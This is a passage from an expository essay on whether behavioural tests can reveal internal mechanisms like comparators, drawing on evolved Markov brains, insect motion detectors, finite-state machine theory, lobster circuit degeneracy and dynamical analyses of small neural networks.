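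Ye also lists twelve hypotheses that the experiments falsified. Most are proposed ways of getting a network to separate itself from the world, rather than rival designs for a comparator. One was that a large, fully connected layer would develop separate regions for self-caused and external changes, but the regions overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Another was that a stronger action would leave a clearer record, but stronger actions improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points.

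This is weaker evidence against the comparator than it may seem, because cancelling the effect of a movement requires information about the movement while it is happening, not a record of it afterwards. The work is also by a single author, and most of its results come from one random starting point. But it illustrates why good prediction alone is poor evidence that a network contains a separate, readable signal for "I did this".

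### A clock, a memory and a comparison

The most detailed comparator in psychology may be the one in scalar expectancy theory, which John Gibbon introduced in 1977 to explain how animals and people judge durations. In its usual form, the theory has three stages: a clock, a memory and a comparator. In the clock, a pacemaker emits pulses, a switch lets them through while an event lasts, and an accumulator counts them. The memory stores counts from earlier events. The comparator then checks the current count against a remembered one, usually by their ratio, to decide whether the new event was longer or shorter.

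The theory takes its name from the scalar property, which means that the spread of people's judgements grows in proportion to the duration they are judging. The noise in the first formula must therefore grow with the stimulus. If each reading has a standard deviation of k times its duration T, then

P("second longer") = Φ((T₂ − T₁)/(k√(T₁² + T₂²)))

With k = 0.1, the formula gives 75 per cent for 10 against 11 and for 20 against 22, but only 63 per cent for 20 against 21. So the smallest difference a subject can reliably notice is a constant fraction of the standard, which is known as Weber's law. The review *Computational models of interval timing* (2016) includes the scalar property among the criteria for judging such models.

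Agents with no built-in clock can meet this criterion. Tehrani-Saleh (2021), in *The Evolution of Fundamental Neural Circuits for Cognition in Silico*, evolved Markov brains to judge tones in a regular rhythm. Each brain had sixteen binary units, including one that received the sound and one that gave the answer. Each trial was a series of identical standard tones with one different tone, the oddball, at a position from fifth to eighth. The brain had to indicate whether the oddball was longer or shorter than the others. The rhythm's period was 10 to 25 time steps, and the standard tone filled about half of it. During evolution, the oddball always started on the beat.

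Tehrani-Saleh ran 50 separate populations for 2,000 generations and studied the best brain from each. On average, these brains scored 98.0 per cent of the maximum. The just noticeable difference averaged 6 per cent of the standard tone and stayed between about 4 and 8 per cent, as Weber's law predicts. The brains showed a bias at the longest period, where a standard tone of 12 steps corresponded to an oddball of 13.8. People's judgements of long tones are also biased, but in the opposite direction.

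Tehrani-Saleh calculated the constant fraction from the averaged answers of all 50 brains. Adami (2024), Tehrani-Saleh's supervisor, points out in *What gets your attention?*, a plain account of the work, that the brains are deterministic. The gradual curve therefore reflects disagreement between brains, not random variation in any one brain's count. A psychologist who saw only the constant fraction might well infer a noisy clock and a comparator. Averaging also produced much of the slope in Beer's labelling curve.

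Oddballs that start off the beat provide a better behavioural test. In the basic clock model, starting a tone earlier or later should not change its perceived duration, because the switch lets pulses through for the same length of time. But McAuley and Fromboluti (2014), in *Attentional entrainment and perceived event duration*, found that human listeners overestimated the duration of late tones and underestimated that of early ones. McAuley and Fromboluti explained this by dynamic attending theory, in which a rhythm causes attention to rise and fall in time with the beat.

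The evolved brains made the same errors, although they had never encountered an oddball off the beat. To find out why, Tehrani-Saleh tracked each brain's state, the pattern of ones and zeros across its units, from one time step to the next. After a few standard tones, the brain settled into a repeating loop of states. In 77.6 per cent of trials, the loop was exactly as long as the rhythm's period. When an oddball differed from the standard, the brain usually left the loop at the moment of the mismatch and went through a different sequence of states before answering.

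With a standard tone of five steps and a period of ten, one brain left the loop and answered "shorter" if the oddball tone stopped after four steps. If the oddball lasted six steps, the sixth input had no effect on the brain's next state, so the brain followed exactly the same path as for the standard and answered "longer". For these tones, the answer depended only on whether sound was still present at the fifth step. No unit held a count of the oddball's length for another part to compare with a stored count of the standard's.

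Tehrani-Saleh nevertheless calls the departure from the loop a "comparison mechanism". The phrase accurately describes the brain as a whole, which responds differently when the oddball doesn't match the standard. The earlier tones set up the loop, which carries information about the standard and so partly fills the role that the theory gives to memory. But the same units carry the rhythm, the expectation and the response to a mismatch. The analysis doesn't identify a separate part that receives two durations and compares them.

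The loops also explain the errors with off-beat tones. A four-step tone that starts two steps late is shorter than the five-step standard, but it ends six steps after the beat, as an on-time six-step tone would. A brain that responds to when the tone ends will therefore misclassify it as longer. The same brain will misclassify a six-step tone as shorter if it starts two steps early, because it ends when an on-time four-step tone would.

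In 56,250 test trials, only one wrong answer came from a state that the brain had not visited in ordinary trials, although the brains passed through an average of about 22 such states. This counts against Tehrani-Saleh's first suspicion, that unfamiliar tones caused errors by pushing the brains into unfamiliar states. In the typical brain, 69.5 per cent of the errors came from the same state in which the brain had correctly judged an on-beat tone with the same ending time. The figure would have been below 10 per cent if the brains had answered from random states.

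Every tone in training began on the beat, so the brains did not need to evolve a way to measure duration separately from ending time. Fitzpatrick's and Beer's agents were in a similar position with width and shape. The off-beat tones separated duration from ending time, and the brains' errors on them showed which one the brains were using. The errors could not show that a loop of states produced the answers, so Tehrani-Saleh had to look inside the brains to find it.

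Tehrani-Saleh suggests that because the brains make errors similar to people's, the underlying computations are similar too. The same kind of inference failed for the clock. A mechanism with peaks of attention on the beat may produce the human pattern, but a loop that depends mainly on when the tone ends also produces it. Not all artificial timers work like these brains, either. *Psychological, Computational and Robotic Models of Time Perception* (Basgol, Ayhan and Ugur, 2020), a review, reports that most artificial timing models showed signs of dedicated timing, including clock-like mechanisms that nobody had built in.

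### A comparator that physiologists could find

Researchers have successfully inferred a comparator from behaviour at least once, when studying how insects see motion. In 1956, Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt published a model based on the turning responses of a beetle. They held the beetle in place inside a striped drum while it walked on a lightweight globe of forking paths, which it turned with its feet. Its choices at the forks showed which way it was trying to turn.

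In another experiment, the light changed at one point in the beetle's view and then at a neighbouring point. The beetle turned in the direction of the sequence if both points brightened or both darkened, and in the opposite direction if one brightened and the other darkened. These responses follow the sign rule for multiplication, in which like signs give a positive and unlike signs give a negative.

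Their model, the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector, compares the signals A and B from two neighbouring receptors. It delays one signal, multiplies it by the other, does the same with the roles exchanged, and subtracts the second product from the first:

R(t) = A(t − Δ)B(t) − B(t − Δ)A(t)

Here Δ is the delay. If a spot of light moves from A to B in the time Δ, the first product is 1 and the second is 0, so R = 1. Movement from B to A gives R = −1. A steady light on both receptors makes both products 1, so R = 0.

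The model also predicts that the detector's average response to moving stripes is greatest when a certain number of stripes pass per second. Doubling the spacing of the stripes should therefore double the speed that produces the strongest response, which would be surprising if the insect simply measured speed. Experimenters found this effect in the turning of flies and in recordings from large motion-sensitive neurons in their brains.

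Physiologists later traced much of the circuit in fruit flies. Each T4 or T5 cell responds most strongly to one direction of motion, with T4 cells responding to brightening edges and T5 cells to darkening ones. Silencing both types eliminates the fly's normal turning response to moving stripes. Large neurons at the next stage perform a subtraction: cells that prefer one direction excite them, and cells that prefer the opposite direction inhibit them through intermediate cells.

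The match is inexact because T4 cells combine signals from more than two neighbouring points and use inhibition as well as something close to multiplication. But the model specified a delay, an interaction between neighbouring receptors and a later subtraction between opposite directions, so physiologists knew what to look for. The width comparator for Beer's agent did not specify how or where the agent would measure width.

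Despite the success in insects, a system that detects motion need not contain the same circuit. Tehrani-Saleh evolved 100 populations of Markov brains for 10,000 generations to distinguish motion in one direction, motion in the other and stationary patterns, using two neighbouring receptors. The resulting circuits differed greatly in the number and types of logic gates they used. Even runs that began with a simple, hand-written Hassenstein-Reichardt detector evolved more complex circuits.

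## Why the same behaviour can come from different circuits

Tehrani-Saleh's motion-detecting brains all did the same job but differed greatly inside. This can also happen in systems with only a few parts. For example, the task in the textbook comparator model is to judge which of two successive stimuli is larger, and a system that does this can be built in at least two ways.

### Two systems with the same answers

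System A has three parts. One stores the size of the first stimulus, x₁, another stores the size of the second, x₂, and the third subtracts:

d = x₂ − x₁

The system answers "second larger" if d is positive and "first larger" if it is negative. The part that subtracts is a comparator, and an engineer could remove it without breaking either store.

System B has a single variable, s, which starts at zero. The first stimulus lowers s by x₁ and the second raises it by x₂, so it ends at

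s = 0 − x₁ + x₂ = x₂ − x₁

The sign of s gives the answer. For stimuli of 10 and 12, System A stores both numbers and outputs 2, while s in System B goes from 0 to −10 and then to 2. No part of System B receives two quantities and compares them. Its variable s holds the first stimulus until the second arrives, and then holds the result. At that point x₁ can no longer be recovered from the system, because stimuli of 50 and 52 would also leave s at 2. System B needs a mechanism to subtract the first stimulus and add the second, but System A also needs one to send the two stimuli to different stores.

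Since d and s are equal for every pair of stimuli, no choice of stimuli can distinguish the two systems. Noise in the stimuli does not distinguish them either. If each stimulus registers with independent noise, both systems follow the comparator model's formula, so a perfect fit to that formula supports both equally.

An experimenter who suspects System B might look for a weakness in it. Perhaps the variable leaks, so that it decays towards zero at a rate λ during the delay T between the stimuli. By the end of the delay, s has shrunk from −x₁ to −e^(−λT)x₁, and the second stimulus brings it to

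s = x₂ − e^(−λT)x₁

Let x₁ = 10, x₂ = 9.5 and λT = 0.1. After the delay, only about 9.05 of x₁ remains, so s is about +0.45 and the system wrongly classifies the second stimulus as larger. It makes the same mistake for any second stimulus between 9.05 and 10, and doubling the delay extends that range down to about 8.19. If an experimenter found that errors grew with the delay in this way, System B would seem to have passed a demanding test.

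But the first store in System A might leak too. It would then hold e^(−λT)x₁ when the second stimulus arrived, the comparator would output x₂ − e^(−λT)x₁, and the two leaky systems would make the same errors for every pair of stimuli and every delay. The test still rules out the leak-free versions of both systems, but it does not favour either leaky version.

Adding a second delay, between the second stimulus and the answer, distinguishes the systems a little better. In System B, the difference shrinks during this delay but keeps its sign. In System A, the sign stays the same only if both stores leak at the same rate. Suppose only the first store leaks, with x₁ = 10, x₂ = 9 and λT = 0.1 as before. The first store has fallen to 9.05 when the second stimulus arrives, so the comparison is correct at first, but the store soon falls below 9 and the answer changes. The experimenter could rule out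 this version of System A, but not the version with matching leaks.

Neuroscientists face a similar choice in explaining how monkeys compare the frequencies of two vibrations a few seconds apart. One proposal is a line attractor, a row of equilibrium points along which activity stays wherever the first stimulus puts it. *Timing over Tuning* (2014), a modelling paper, argues that this requires very precise connection strengths, and proposes a circuit whose activity drifts. The drift loses the exact frequency, but a higher frequency still leaves more activity than a lower one. *From Fixed Points to Chaos* (Barak, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) compared a line attractor with a randomly connected network that did the task through a weighted sum of its neurons' activity, and with a network that started with random connections and learned by adjusting them.

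Earlier models of duration comparison used separate circuits for timing and memory, much as scalar expectancy theory has a separate clock and memory. *A Recurrent Neural Network Model Accounts for Both Timing and Working Memory* (Chinoy, Tanwar and Buonomano, 2022) uses one network for both.

### What tests on a finite machine can establish

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine only by supplying inputs and watching outputs. His paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, deals with finite-state machines, which have a limited number of states. Each state has an output, and the current state and input determine the next state. A Markov brain with deterministic gates is a machine of this kind.

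Moore proved that for any finite experiment on any machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results but would differ in some further experiment. One example is a copy of the original machine with an added counter that does nothing until the experiment is over, then reverses every output. A longer experiment could distinguish this copy from the original, but it would miss a copy whose counter outlasted that experiment too.

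A counter needs states of its own, so the problem becomes manageable if the experimenter knows that the machine has at most K states. Such a machine can get from its initial state to any other reachable state in fewer than K steps, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains. An experimenter who can reset the machine can therefore reach every one of these states by trying every sequence of K inputs.

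Visiting every state is not quite enough to identify the machine. For example, two machines might each have three states and one button. As someone presses the button, the first outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, cycling through all three states. The second outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, because it goes back to its second state instead of its first. The outputs first differ at the fifth. Moore's results imply that if two machines with at most K states each differ at all, they will differ somewhere in the first 2K − 1 outputs, counting the one before any input, which is five outputs for K = 3.

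The number of tests is then finite but may be enormous. For a machine with ten states and one binary input, there are 2¹⁸ (262,144) input sequences of the required length. The Markov brains that judged tones had sixteen binary units and so up to 65,536 states. The required length could therefore reach 131,070 inputs, and nobody could try every sequence that long. Well-chosen tests can use far fewer sequences, but a psychophysical experiment on such a brain still covers only a tiny part of its possible behaviour.

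What an experimenter can infer also depends on whether the machine can be reset. Moore described a machine in which an experimenter can distinguish any two states, yet cannot always discover from a single run which state the machine started in. Any first input leads from two of the possible starting states to the same state, and no later input can then distinguish them. An experimenter can restart a simulated agent from the same state and try a different input, whereas an animal carries the effects of each trial into the next.

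Even exhaustive testing would establish only the machine's behaviour. The MIT lecture shows two machines, one with two states and one with five, that nobody could tell apart from outside. Among all the machines that behave in a given way from a given start, the one with the fewest states is unique except for the names of the states. But evolution doesn't favour that machine unless the fitness function rewards having fewer states. A list of states also doesn't specify a circuit, because two binary units can encode the same four states in several ways, each requiring different gates. System B is simpler than System A, but that is no evidence that an evolved agent works like System B.

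### Changing the coordinates of a linear system

Systems A and B have variables that change continuously, so Moore's theorems do not apply to them directly. But there is a similar result for linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables and inputs. Engineers write such a system as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

In these equations, x is the list of the system's variables, u its inputs and y its outputs. The letters A, B and C now stand for matrices of weights, not for the two systems. Let T be any invertible matrix, and define a new list of variables, z = Tx. Substituting x = T⁻¹z gives

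dz/dt = TAT⁻¹z + TBu

y = CT⁻¹z

If the two systems start in corresponding states, they produce the same output for every input. There are infinitely many choices of T, and the weights in TAT⁻¹ may look nothing like those in A. Two variables that are unconnected in one system may be strongly connected in the other.

This relates System A to System B exactly. Let the two stores be m₁ and m₂, with the same leak λ, and let u₁ and u₂ be the inputs from the first and second stimulus:

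dm₁/dt = −λm₁ + u₁

dm₂/dt = −λm₂ + u₂

y = m₂ − m₁

Now describe the system by the difference p = m₂ − m₁ and the sum q = m₂ + m₁:

dp/dt = −λp + u₂ − u₁

dq/dt = −λq + u₂ + u₁

y = p

Since q affects neither p nor the output, deleting it leaves System B with a leak. If the stores leaked at different rates, q would affect p, and no system with one variable could match the behaviour. The wait before the answer could therefore rule out that version.

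Behaviour can therefore reveal the rates at which a linear system's activity decays, but not which physical part holds which variable. In the nonlinear networks that control most agents, fewer circuits can produce the same behaviour. The logistic function in a CTRNN acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons' states usually gives equations that no longer describe a CTRNN. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, Albertini and Sontag (1993) proved that if two networks of a closely related type have exactly the same input-output behaviour, they almost always have the same number of neurons and the same weights, apart from the order of the neurons and some reversals of sign.

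The theorem conflicts less with this section's earlier arguments than it seems to, because it assumes that the experimenter knows the type of network, can supply any input and can measure the output exactly. Someone who tests Beer's agent from outside has none of these advantages. The agent's own movements partly determine its input, and the main measurement is how far it ends up from the object. The theorem also leaves open whether two networks that behave almost identically might have very different weights.

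Psychologists must also decide how to divide an ability into parts before they can look for the parts. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, cites the philosopher Barbara Von Eckardt's point that such a division gives only a possible explanation, since the same ability can usually be divided in several ways. A common remedy is to look for a physical component that matches each part. Schierwagen warns that many components may share one function, and that one component may have several functions, as the variable in System B does. He concludes that scientists must abandon the assumption that they can understand complex cognitive systems by taking them apart. That conclusion is too general, since physiologists traced much of the fly's motion detector, but his warning about matching parts to functions is sound.

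### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures produce the same function. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, measured how common this is in a model of a small circuit from the lobster's stomach. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. The model had one neuron of each type and seven inhibitory synapses. Prinz and colleagues gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, ranging from zero to strong enough to clamp the receiving neuron's voltage. They also used five or six versions of each neuron, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

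About 20 per cent of the circuits (4,047,375) produced bursts in the correct order. Prinz and colleagues then required fifteen features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to lie within two standard deviations of the average recorded from 99 lobsters. The 452,516 circuits that passed, 2.2 per cent of the total, included all 150 possible combinations of neurons.

Matching the circuits' behaviour more closely did little to narrow the range of synaptic strengths. Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and for each one collected the circuits that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on all fifteen features. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and within each group the strengths of most synapses still varied over the whole functional range.

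The behaviour did constrain a few things. The synapse from the second neuron in the firing order to the third was nearly always weak in the circuits that passed. It was stronger than 3 nanosiemens, on a scale up to 100, in only 0.1 per cent of them, and it is also weak in real lobsters. The three groups used different versions of the pacemaker neuron, so an observer could also learn about that neuron from the period of the rhythm. An observer could infer these facts from the rhythm with some confidence, but not most of the other synaptic strengths.

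Prinz and colleagues call their circuits semi-realistic and point out that additional requirements could reduce the number that qualify. For example, a real circuit also has to work when chemicals released by other neurons change its properties. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* took 100 versions of an extended model, all with similar rhythms but very different internal values, and changed those values at random by up to 100 per cent. Some versions lost the rhythm sooner than others, but despite their different values, all were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own properties than to changes in the synapses.

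### Whether a task fixes the dynamics

Uncertainty about the wiring may not matter much if every network that does a task moves through its states in essentially the same way. A researcher could then infer those dynamics from the task and ignore the individual weights. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks per task, using 30 random starting points for each combination of four network types, two activation functions (the curve that converts a unit's input into its output), three sizes and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

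In one task, the network had to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three input lines was positive or negative. In another, it had to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by its input. In the third, it had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues first compared activity patterns in pairs of networks, after applying the linear transformation that best aligned each pair. The patterns still differed by network type and activation function. On the third task, a trained and an untrained network with the same activation function could have more similar activity than two trained networks with different activation functions. Similar activity was therefore a poor sign that two networks did the same thing.

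The equilibrium points were much more alike across networks. On the memory task, a typical network had eight stable points, one for each combination of three remembered pulses, and unstable points between them that directed activity to the correct one. On the sine-wave task, each frequency had one equilibrium point, and activity circled around it. On the adding task, the equilibrium points lay roughly along a line, so the network could hold a running total.

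This is good evidence, with some qualifications, that a task can constrain a network's dynamics more tightly than its other properties. The method could compare only networks with the same number of equilibrium points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the others, less than 10 per cent of the total. The arrangement of points on the adding task still varied with the activation function. The simplest type of network held the total in one direction of its state space, while the more complex types spread it over several. The result for the memory task is close to a logical requirement, because a network that must hold any of eight outputs indefinitely needs a separate lasting state for each.

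Later experiments showed more variety. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained networks on three tasks, including the delayed comparison of two stimuli. Each task produced several kinds of solution, and some of the differences appeared only on inputs outside the training range. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that more complex tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. So the reply is partly right, and how far it holds depends on the task.

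Even where it holds, it does not show which modules a network has. When their leaks match, Systems A and B have the same dynamics apart from one idle variable, but only System A has a comparator. A researcher interested only in dynamics could treat them as the same system, but would no longer be asking whether it contains a comparator.

### Narrowing the candidates

Limiting a system's size is useful only if it limits what the system can store. Beer fixed the number of neurons in his agent, but a noiseless continuous variable can in principle hold unlimited information, so having few neurons does not imply having few states. A more practical approach is to ask for information that a smaller system could not provide. After the second stimulus, the experimenter could ask for the size of the first. System B cannot answer, because it has kept only the difference. A person who answers correctly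 must have kept more than the difference, although they might not have used the extra information to make the comparison.

Timing can also rule out some versions. Suppose the second stimulus raises the variable in System B steadily over one second. If x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 20, the variable passes zero after half a second, and the system could then answer "second larger". A version of System A that waits for the second stimulus to finish before subtracting could not answer that soon, but a version that subtracts continuously could.

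Noise can make systems behave differently when they would otherwise behave identically. Suppose the stimuli register exactly and nothing leaks, but random noise adds 1 to the variance of each stored quantity every second. The stimuli differ by 4 and are four seconds apart. If the systems answer immediately after the second stimulus, both are right about 98 per cent of the time. If they wait another four seconds, both of System A's stores gain noise, for a total variance of 12, while System B's single variable has a variance of 8. Accuracy falls to about 88 per cent in System A and 92 per cent in System B.

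Errors and responses to untrained stimuli often reveal more about a circuit than correct answers do, because selection or training has usually made different circuits give the same correct answers. The experimenter needs a stimulus to which the candidate circuits would respond differently, such as the off-beat tones for Tehrani-Saleh's brains or the objects about 40 units wide for Beer's agent.

A researcher can always adjust a candidate after such a test. If the second store in System A gained no noise, System A would be as accurate as System B after any combination of delays. The researcher would then have to change a value inside the system to tell the two apart.

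## Following the network's activity through state space

Anyone who has an agent's equations can calculate how its state will change from any starting point without first guessing at a circuit, but the results are hard to interpret. Beer wrote the network, body and falling object as one system, looked for a low-dimensional view of its activity, and froze the object in place to see where the activity was heading. This analysis explained why his agent catches objects about 40 units wide, and it led him to predict mistakes he had not yet observed the agent make.

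### Two bundles of trajectories

Fourteen of the system's sixteen variables are the states of neurons, which obey the CTRNN equation. The other two are the object's horizontal position relative to the agent, x, and its height, y:

dx/dt = 5(o₁₃ − o₁₄)

dy/dt = −3

Here o₁₃ and o₁₄ are the outputs of the two motor neurons. The object's position determines the input to the sensory neurons, and the motor neurons change that position, so the two halves of the system must be solved together. A network, body and environment treated as one dynamical system is called a coupled system.

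Because y is always falling, the coupled system has no equilibrium points, so a catch cannot be a stable state that the whole system settles into. This follows from the equations, without any simulation.

Beer plotted a few variables at a time, looking for a combination that showed structure. The clearest view used x, y and the output of interneuron 9. In this view, the 24 trials begin as a line of points and soon separate into two bundles of trajectories, according to which side of the agent the object started on. For circles, the most central trial on each side joins the opposite bundle. The bundles cross each time the agent scans. At a crossing, the object is directly overhead in both bundles, but it is moving left in one and right in the other. The position is the same, so the difference must lie in the network's state, and a plot of x and y alone would not be enough.

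When the object is a circle, the bundles cross three times. Where they would cross a fourth time, they merge and follow the path of an object that started exactly in the centre, and the agent catches the circle.

As the object changes from a circle towards a diamond, the bundles keep their basic shape, but each scan happens earlier in the fall, which Beer describes as unwinding. More and more trajectories miss the final meeting and move away from the centre instead, and when α reaches 0.5, none of them meet there. At about 0.8, the bundles have unwound so far that they begin to merge at the third crossing, producing the unexpected peak in catching near 0.85. The starting positions switched in the same order at this peak as at the main boundary because the same bundles were merging, one crossing earlier. For a full diamond, the bundles cross twice and then separate.

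Two crossings remained. If wider objects continued to unwind the bundles, the bundles should merge at the second crossing and, at greater widths, at the first, giving two more ranges of width in which the agent catches objects it should avoid. Beer tested diamonds from 30 to 100 units wide and found both ranges. Catches reappeared between widths of about 47.7 and 54.5, and again from about 59, beyond which they slowly became more frequent. The bundles also behaved as he expected. They merged at the second crossing at a width of 51.2, had unwound past it at 54.8, and merged at the first crossing at 66.

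This is much better evidence than a curve fitted to the original peak. A width comparator could match the new peaks only if someone added a threshold for each one after finding that peak. Beer admits, though, that the bundles mainly describe what the trajectories do. To explain why they cross and unwind, he had to separate the agent from its environment.

### Where the activity is heading

If the object stays at one position, the sensory inputs are constant, and Beer found that the network then always settles at an equilibrium point. For each position of the object, he calculated the stable equilibrium points and the horizontal velocity the agent would have at each. He calls the resulting map a steady-state velocity field. In some regions of the map, the agent would move to centre the object, in others it would move away, and in a few it would stop. Some positions have more than one stable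 equilibrium point, and there the final velocity depends on the network's earlier state.

In a real trial, the network rarely reaches the equilibrium point for the object's current position, because the object moves first. A single neuron with no self-connection shows the effect. If its input I rises at a steady rate v, its equilibrium point is at s = vt, and the neuron obeys

τ ds/dt = vt − s

After an initial adjustment, the solution is s = v(t − τ). The state follows the equilibrium point at the same speed but stays a distance vτ behind it. A slower neuron or a faster input makes the gap larger. Beer calls the corresponding lag in his agent "neuronal inertia". No single formula gives the size of that lag, because the agent's neurons interact and its inputs sometimes jump.

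The map and the lag together produce the scanning. While a circle is to one side, the map gives a velocity that would centre it. When the circle reaches the midline, the network is still responding to where the circle was, so the agent overshoots. The circle is now in a centring region on the other side, which eventually turns the agent back. This happens several times, until the circle enters a central region where the equilibrium velocity is zero. By then, too little inertia remains to carry the agent out again, and it stops underneath the circle. When Beer reduced the lag by speeding up the interneurons, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

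The avoidance regions around the midline are larger and extend higher for a diamond than for a circle. At the second change of direction, a circle passes only through centring regions, but a diamond enters the top of an avoidance region, which causes the agent's pause. A centring region then turns the agent towards the diamond once more, before the avoidance region pushes the agent away permanently.

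The object's width affects this map through the geometry of the eye. When an object covers the middle five rays, or all seven, the sensory neurons inhibit the interneurons more than they excite them. The interneurons then fall silent and the agent has no reason to move either way, which is what creates the central region of zero velocity. An object of width w directly overhead begins to cover five rays at a height of

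y = m₆w/2

where m₆ is the slope of the sixth ray. If the seven rays are evenly spaced, this ray is 10 degrees from the vertical and m₆ is about 5.67. The region therefore begins at a height of about 85 for a width of 30, and about 120 for a width of 42.4. A wider object covers the five rays earlier in its fall. The agent's response can depend on width without any part of the network storing the width or comparing it with a limit of 33.

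Beer used this geometry to predict where each range of catches should begin. For a width of 30, the fourth crossing occurs on average 13.6 units below the top of the central region. He assumed that an earlier crossing, at height h, would need the same depth to trap the agent, which gives

w = 2(h + 13.6)/m₆

The predicted widths for the other three crossings were fairly accurate. Only those three test the formula, because the figure of 13.6 came from the circle. Beer also already knew roughly where the first of the three was. The map also explains how each range ends. As the object gets wider, the surrounding avoidance regions grow until they push the agent away before the object enters the central region. The last range is an exception, because the lower part of the zero-velocity region is by then so large that no trajectory can avoid it.

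The map alone does not determine the outcome of an individual trial. Beer compared four trials, in which the agent caught a circle, wrongly avoided a circle, avoided a diamond and wrongly caught a diamond. All four objects passed through the central region, and if Beer had frozen any of them there, the agent would eventually have stopped. In the two catches, the network reached the equilibrium point while the object was still inside the region. The trial with the wrongly avoided circle began similarly, but a difference in the network's state led to a larger movement, which carried the circle out of the region before the agent could stop.

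These details limit what the map can explain. Beer notes that such a map can be mathematically rigorous when the network settles much faster than its inputs change. In his agent, the network settles about as fast as its inputs change, so the map shows only which way the activity is being pulled, and the full equations are needed to show how far it gets. He tested part of the remaining explanation by briefly cutting one connection during a scan.

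### A finite-state machine in three neurons

Sometimes this kind of analysis supports a simpler model of what the network does. In Phattanasri and colleagues' learning task, an agent smells one of two foods and must open its mouth if the food is edible. The first food is edible in environment A and the second in environment B. Some time after each response, the agent receives a positive signal if it was right and a negative one if it was wrong. When the environment changes, the agent inevitably makes a mistake. It must then change its response to both smells, including the one it has not yet met in the new environment.

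A circuit of three neurons learned the task almost perfectly, even though the strengths of its connections were fixed. It scored 99.97 per cent in a test on sequences of ten trials, each with one change of environment. A psychologist might well mistakenly propose a separate learning mechanism that adjusts the connections responsible for behaviour. Recordings would even seem to support this, because the output of neuron 3 closely matched that of the mouth neuron in environment B and was nearly its mirror image in environment A, as if a connection between them had changed sign.

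Phattanasri and colleagues looked for the memory by holding the inputs constant. Only five input conditions matter: no input, each of the two smells, and each of the two signals. With no input, the circuit has two stable equilibrium points. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of states from which activity moves towards that point. The basin that contains the circuit's current state serves as its memory of the environment.

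Suppose the circuit has been in environment A and the environment changes to B. The first smell arrives, the circuit opens the mouth as before, and the negative signal follows. While this signal lasts, the circuit has only one stable equilibrium point, and the state moves towards it. When the signal ends, the state is in the other basin. The next time the first smell arrives, activity starts from a different place and follows a different path, so the mouth stays closed. The single neuron with a self-connection of 8 stored the sign of a pulse in much the same way.

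Phattanasri and colleagues then recorded the circuit's state only at the end of each smell and each signal. The recorded states formed separate clusters of eight kinds, one for each combination of the two environments and the four possible events. Treating each kind as a single state, and the paths between them as transitions, gives a finite-state machine that performs the task correctly. Two of its states are redundant, so it reduces to a machine with six states. Other successful circuits gave different machines, but all reduced to the same smallest machine.

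This machine has better support than one inferred from the mouth movements alone, because its states correspond to clusters the researchers found in the circuit's activity. It predicts what the circuit will do in any ordinary sequence of trials. But Phattanasri and colleagues stress that it only summarises normal operation and is not equivalent to the circuit's dynamics. A recorded state need not be an equilibrium point, so the circuit might hold it only for a limited time, whereas the machine would stay in it indefinitely. The clusters also contain smaller groups that depend on how the circuit reached the cluster, and the machine does not specify what happens if something pushes the activity outside its usual range.

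The machine's states, such as "Environment A", are regions in the state space of all three neurons rather than modules, so removing a neuron could not delete that memory and leave the rest of the circuit intact. The match with a finite-state machine may also depend heavily on the task. Phattanasri and colleagues note that the task has an unusually rigid structure of separate trials, which most animal learning lacks.

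They also evolved circuits with connections that could change. Only two of fifteen searches with six neurons succeeded. In the best circuit, the connections changed about as quickly as the neurons' activity, too fast to accumulate information over a whole trial. These connections acted more like extra neurons than like a store of what the agent had learned. Finding changeable connections in a circuit that learns is not enough to show that they store what it has learned.

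### Networks fitted to an animal's choices

Researchers usually don't know the equations that govern an animal's brain, so Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted small networks to animals' choices and analysed the networks. In one task, monkeys chose between two options, one rewarded 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the probabilities swapped at an unannounced moment. The network received the previous choice and its result, and the researchers adjusted its weights until it predicted the next choice as well as possible.

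Networks with between one and four units were enough for the animal tasks. They predicted choices better than more than thirty established psychological models, even when a network and a model had the same number of changing variables. With one unit, the whole state of the network is its current preference, which Ji-An and colleagues measured as

L = ln(P₁/P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of choosing the two options. L is zero when the network is indifferent and about 1.39 when it chooses the first option 80 per cent of the time. For each combination of choice and result, they plotted the change in L against L itself. Places where the change is zero are equilibrium points, the preferences that the network would approach if the same thing kept happening.

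These plots can distinguish theories of learning. In the simplest reinforcement-learning models, an unrewarded choice makes the animal less sure of its preference. In a Bayesian model of this task, which infers which option is currently better, an unrewarded choice counts as evidence for the other option. In the network fitted to one monkey, unrewarded choices moved the preference towards indifference, as in reinforcement learning. A network with two units showed a new pattern, in which the value of the chosen option drifted towards that of the other option, rather than towards zero, after an unrewarded choice. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a standard model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

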